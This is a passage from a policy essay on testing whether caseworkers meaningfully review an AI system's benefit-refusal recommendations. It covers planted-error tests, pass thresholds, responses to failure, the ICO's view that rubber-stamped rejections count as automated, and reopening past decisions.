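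These reasons justify review only if claimants get a hearing, a caseworker who uses discretion and an official who takes responsibility, and an agency can also test for these. It can check for hearings by counting how often caseworkers contacted a claimant before refusing support, and how often the reply changed the decision. If they contacted 30 of the 1,000 people they refused, the other 970 had no hearing. It can test discretion by giving the same difficult file to several caseworkers and comparing their reasons. There may be no single correct answer, but if the result depends mainly on which caseworker handles the file, claimants are not receiving individual justice. It can test responsibility by asking the named official to explain a past decision and say what she could have done differently. Rubber-stamping would fail all three tests, so an agency can't defend it by appealing to values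 other than accuracy.

Genuine review may still increase the number of errors. In the earlier example of a machine that is wrong in 5% of claims, the caseworkers added three or four errors per 1,000 claims. An agency could reasonably accept that in return for 1,000 proper hearings, particularly if the extra errors are mostly wrongful awards. It should publish the figure, because the people who receive the wrong decisions bear the consequences.

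The agency may also be able to provide hearings using less staff time. It could send each claimant a notice of the proposed refusal, with reasons, and hold the decision until an official has heard anyone who objects. If one in five of 2,000 claimants responded, the six reviewers would have 108 minutes for each of them, instead of 21.6 minutes for everyone. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the notice may not respond. The agency would need to telephone those it has reason to worry about, and check whether the people who stay silent have stronger claims than it assumed.

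### When review fails its test

An agency should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. For example, its committee could require the lower end of the 95% interval for the share of planted errors caught to be at least 50%. Catching 60 out of 100 would just pass, while 55 would not. This rule also gives the agency a reason to run a large enough test, because a small one produces a wider interval, which makes it harder to pass.

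The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If caseworkers caught the errors when they opened the payslip but seldom opened it, the agency can change the screen or allow more time, and then test again. If they opened it and still missed the back pay, they need training. In the meantime, the agency should stop the machine from recommending refusal in the affected claims, or send fewer claims through the process. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system. That person should not be the manager whose project depends on passing the test. The agency should repeat the test whenever it adopts a new version of the model, because reviewers who learned the old version's mistakes may miss different ones.

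If repeated changes don't help, the agency has to compare the alternatives. It should withdraw the AI if people do better alone than with it, as they might in the bail court. It should automate openly if the machine alone is more accurate, the law allows automation, and claimants can still get a proper hearing. If neither is good enough, it shouldn't use the system for these decisions. Keeping the reviewer for appearances is the worst choice, because claimants would go on trusting a safeguard that the agency knows has failed.

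Rubber-stamping may also be unlawful. In an example from the ICO, recruitment software marks some candidates red and a manager rejects them with a click. The regulator treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager gives real consideration to the successful candidates. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A low score on planted errors does not alone prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer can miss things. But if the records show that a reviewer rejected candidates in seconds without opening their files, the employer may have to give them the information and the right to contest that go with an automated decision.

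A failed test also casts doubt on decisions the agency has already made. If the machine is wrong in 10% of the 2,000 claims that go to review each month, and caseworkers catch 60% of those errors, 80 claimants a month receive a wrong decision, or 400 over the five months of the test. The agency now knows which kinds of error its caseworkers tend to miss, so it can search its records for claims with the same features and reopen them, starting with the refusals.
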